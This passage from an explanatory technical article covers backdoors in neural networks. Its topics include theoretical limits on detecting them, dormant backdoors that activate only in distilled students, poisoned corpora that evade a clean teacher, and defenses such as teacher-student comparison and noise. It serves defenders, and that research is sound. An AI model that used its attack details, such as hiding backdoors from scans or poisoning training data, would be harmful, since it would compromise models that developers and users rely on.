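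Later proofs cover some deeper networks. One applies to arbitrary networks, including language models, but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical technique for making a program unreadable without changing what it computes. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that even the clean models in that proof must contain obfuscated circuits, which ordinary models do not.

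Their own proof covers deep networks with a random first layer that stays frozen during training, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor lets the attacker change any input considerably while barely changing the output. For any scanner, whatever its computing power, the difference between d and f is at most about √(m/n), where the first layer reduces n input values to m. With a million inputs and m = 100, that is about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The limit is this low because clean networks of this kind also contain pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output. The attacker has the advantage of knowing how to find these pairs.

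Backdoors planted only through mislabelled training examples cannot be as secret as cryptographic ones. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that training a model to have such a backdoor also teaches it to tell triggered inputs from clean ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well. But the defender needs triggered examples first, so this does not guarantee that a scan of an unknown teacher will find a backdoor. It could help a developer who has found poisoned examples in a corpus and wants to build a filter.

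The theorem for query access also implies that distillation can produce a student without the backdoor. If no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored teacher and the original disagree, an ordinary transfer corpus will almost certainly contain no such input. A student that copies the teacher's labels then gets the same training data as it would from the original, so it does not inherit the backdoor. This argument fails if the attacker can add inputs to the corpus. It also does not apply to students that match the teacher's features, because the theorem does not cover internal values.

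### The assumptions after the results of 2026

AI systems overturned some long-standing beliefs about hard problems in 2026, but none of the published results refutes the assumptions behind these theorems.

In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, needs exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly 2 to the power of n · log log n / √(log n), up to constants in the exponent. This is less than exponential but grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the algorithm is not efficient in the theorem's sense.

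Anthropic's November lattice results come closer, with a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose algebraic properties make cryptography faster. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the advantage appears only at sizes far beyond those in current standards. The proof for random Fourier features relies on lattices without this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on these unstructured lattices, and that some of its other results strengthen the case that they are secure.

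The assumption about sparse principal component analysis relies in turn on the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of k mutually connected points hidden in a random network of n points. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) confirms that nobody knows an efficient way to find the group when k is much smaller than √n.

*An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography now in use. The statement does not name the algorithms, so they may include signature schemes. However, the theorem needs only one secure signature scheme, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include signatures.

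Bogdanov and colleagues use a cryptographic assumption only to show that nobody except the person who planted the backdoor can exploit it. The limit on detection does not depend on that assumption, so even a major cryptographic breakthrough would not help a scanner with their networks.

### Recognising a triggered input

A developer who cannot tell whether a teacher has a backdoor may still be able to tell whether a particular input sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this as a game:

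1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that differs from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with x*, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger matters, because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to hide the backdoor.

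With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible a type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions of that type can assign every possible combination of labels. The defender uses samples of the function's answers to predict its answer to the suspicious input, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input. The method works when the backdoor affects so few inputs that the samples rarely include one.

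If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, VC · ε is 0.0001 and the defender almost always wins. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing. A network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for a teacher with billions of weights the guarantee covers only extremely rare triggers, not a common topic or writing style.

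Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can protect all circuits of moderate size. Large networks can compute such circuits, so no practical filter for a transfer corpus would work on every conceivable teacher, though ordinary training may never produce the difficult cases. Efficient defenders can protect any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Small decision trees are even easier to defend than to learn when all inputs are equally likely.

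### Backdoors that appear only after distillation

Even when a scan correctly finds no working backdoor in the teacher, students distilled from it can have one. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a dormant backdoor in an image classifier. The teacher's attack success rate was only 1.5%, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the teacher. Students distilled from it on clean CIFAR-10 images had attack success rates of 77% to almost 100%.

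A longer search of the teacher would not have helped, because the trigger hardly changed its answers, and checking the corpus would not have helped either, because it contained no triggers. The students must have acquired the backdoor from the teacher's responses to ordinary pictures, as the French-speaking students did from lists of numbers.

It takes deliberate effort to build a teacher that passes a scan but still transmits a backdoor to its students. When *Taught Well Learned Ill* tested a simpler way to hide an existing backdoor, the backdoor often failed to reach the students. The threat therefore comes mainly from attackers who expect people to distil their models, though they don't need to know which distillation method a developer will use. The experiments covered image classifiers, so they do not show how easily an attacker could do the same to a chatbot. The paper recommends that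 developers always scan the student, even if the teacher has passed.

### A clean teacher and a poisoned corpus

A clean teacher normally protects the student partly from a poisoned corpus. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a deer and labels it "frog". The teacher still classifies the picture as "deer", and training on that output makes the student less likely to learn the false label.

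In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Mitra and colleagues (2025) tested pictures that defeat this protection. The pictures look like deer to a person, but the clean teacher classifies them as frogs. The teacher's classification matches the label, and the student learns to associate the trigger with "frog". The teacher does not respond to the trigger on ordinary pictures, so scanning it does not reveal the backdoor.

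In the main tests, all the training pictures of one class were poisoned, but the attack remained effective when only 10% of them were. In CIFAR-10, that is 500 of the 5,000 deer pictures, or about 1% of the whole training set. Relying on the teacher alone instead of the supplied labels does not remove the problem, because the teacher's answers are also wrong.

A second classifier, from a different family and publisher, may disagree with the teacher about these pictures. If it misclassifies 7% of 50,000 clean pictures, it will produce about 3,500 harmless disagreements. CIFAR-10 has 90 ordered pairs of classes, so this averages about 39 per pair. Several hundred deer labelled as frogs would therefore stand out. The check is weaker if the pictures fool both models, which happens with some adversarial examples.

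The corpus is the student's training data, so after distillation the developer can also check it with spectral signatures or activation clustering, using the student's activations.

### Comparing the teacher with the student

Scanning the student can expose a backdoor from any of these sources, if it is a kind the scanner can detect. The student is smaller than the teacher, so scanning it usually takes less compute. The student scan needs its own threshold, preferably set using clean students that the developer distilled in the same way. Scanning both models raises the chance of a false alarm. If two independent scans each flag 5% of clean models, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

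If the scan proposes a trigger, the developer should test it on both models with the same inputs. With control strings included, the developer can compare the two models' selectivity, S (the rate with the trigger minus the average rate with the controls). The change is

D = S for the student − S for the teacher

Suppose the student produces the target on 80% of inputs with the candidate trigger and 6% with the controls, while the teacher's rates are 2% and 1%. Then D = 0.74 − 0.01 = 0.73, so distillation has added a selective response that the teacher lacked. For images, the controls can be patches of the same size with different patterns.

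To find the source, the developer can distil a second student from the same teacher on a different, trusted corpus.

| Teacher responds selectively | First student does | Second student does | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A working backdoor in the teacher |
| Yes | Yes | No | The teacher's backdoor, passed on by triggered inputs in the first corpus |
| No | Yes | Yes | A dormant backdoor in the teacher |
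| No | Yes | No | A poisoned corpus |

These explanations are likely but not proven. For example, small models can have natural triggers that large ones lack, which would produce the third pattern without any attack. Comparing the student with one distilled from an unrelated teacher would help rule this out. Such comparisons need not take much compute for small models, as Sumit and colleagues ran their Qwen and Llama experiments on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory.

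Lukas and Kerschbaum's calibrated trigger inversion looks for a pattern that changes a suspect model's answer but not a repaired copy's. A developer could also adapt this method to look for a pattern that changes the student's answer but not the teacher's. This would suit backdoors that are dormant in the teacher or come from a poisoned corpus, but it would miss an ordinary inherited backdoor, which affects both models.

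### Distilling without a verdict

Some methods are designed to keep backdoors out of the student whether or not a scan has found one in the teacher. Hong, Zeng and colleagues introduced Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation in 2023 for developers who have no transfer corpus and generate artificial inputs instead. The method reduces the influence of artificial inputs that seem to carry backdoor information, then searches the student for backdoor-like behaviour and trains it away. RobustKD, from 2024, is meant to clean the teacher's features before the student learns to match them.

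Both methods aim to reduce the risk, but neither guarantees a clean student. A developer can measure the remaining risk by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the teacher, distilling with and without the protection, and comparing the students' attack success rates. The test should include a trigger that appears in the corpus. Both methods predate the work on dormant backdoors. Cleaning the teacher's features may achieve little when the backdoor is not yet active in the teacher, and a method that also examines the student has a better chance of detecting it.

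Theorists have also studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them. Christiano and colleagues describe 2024 work by Goldwasser, Shafer and others on recovering accurate answers from a model that may have a backdoor, without first deciding whether it does. The guarantees cover simple mathematical functions, such as those that are almost linear, and do not extend to large networks.

For models that take images or other numerical inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a remedy that adds random noise to each input before it reaches the model. The noise can cancel the effect of the attacker's slight alteration, but the defender must know roughly how large that alteration is. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a larger alteration, and adding enough noise to counter it may make the model useless on clean inputs. A few rounds of further training are not a reliable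 alternative, because the backdoors in their query-access theorem can survive them.
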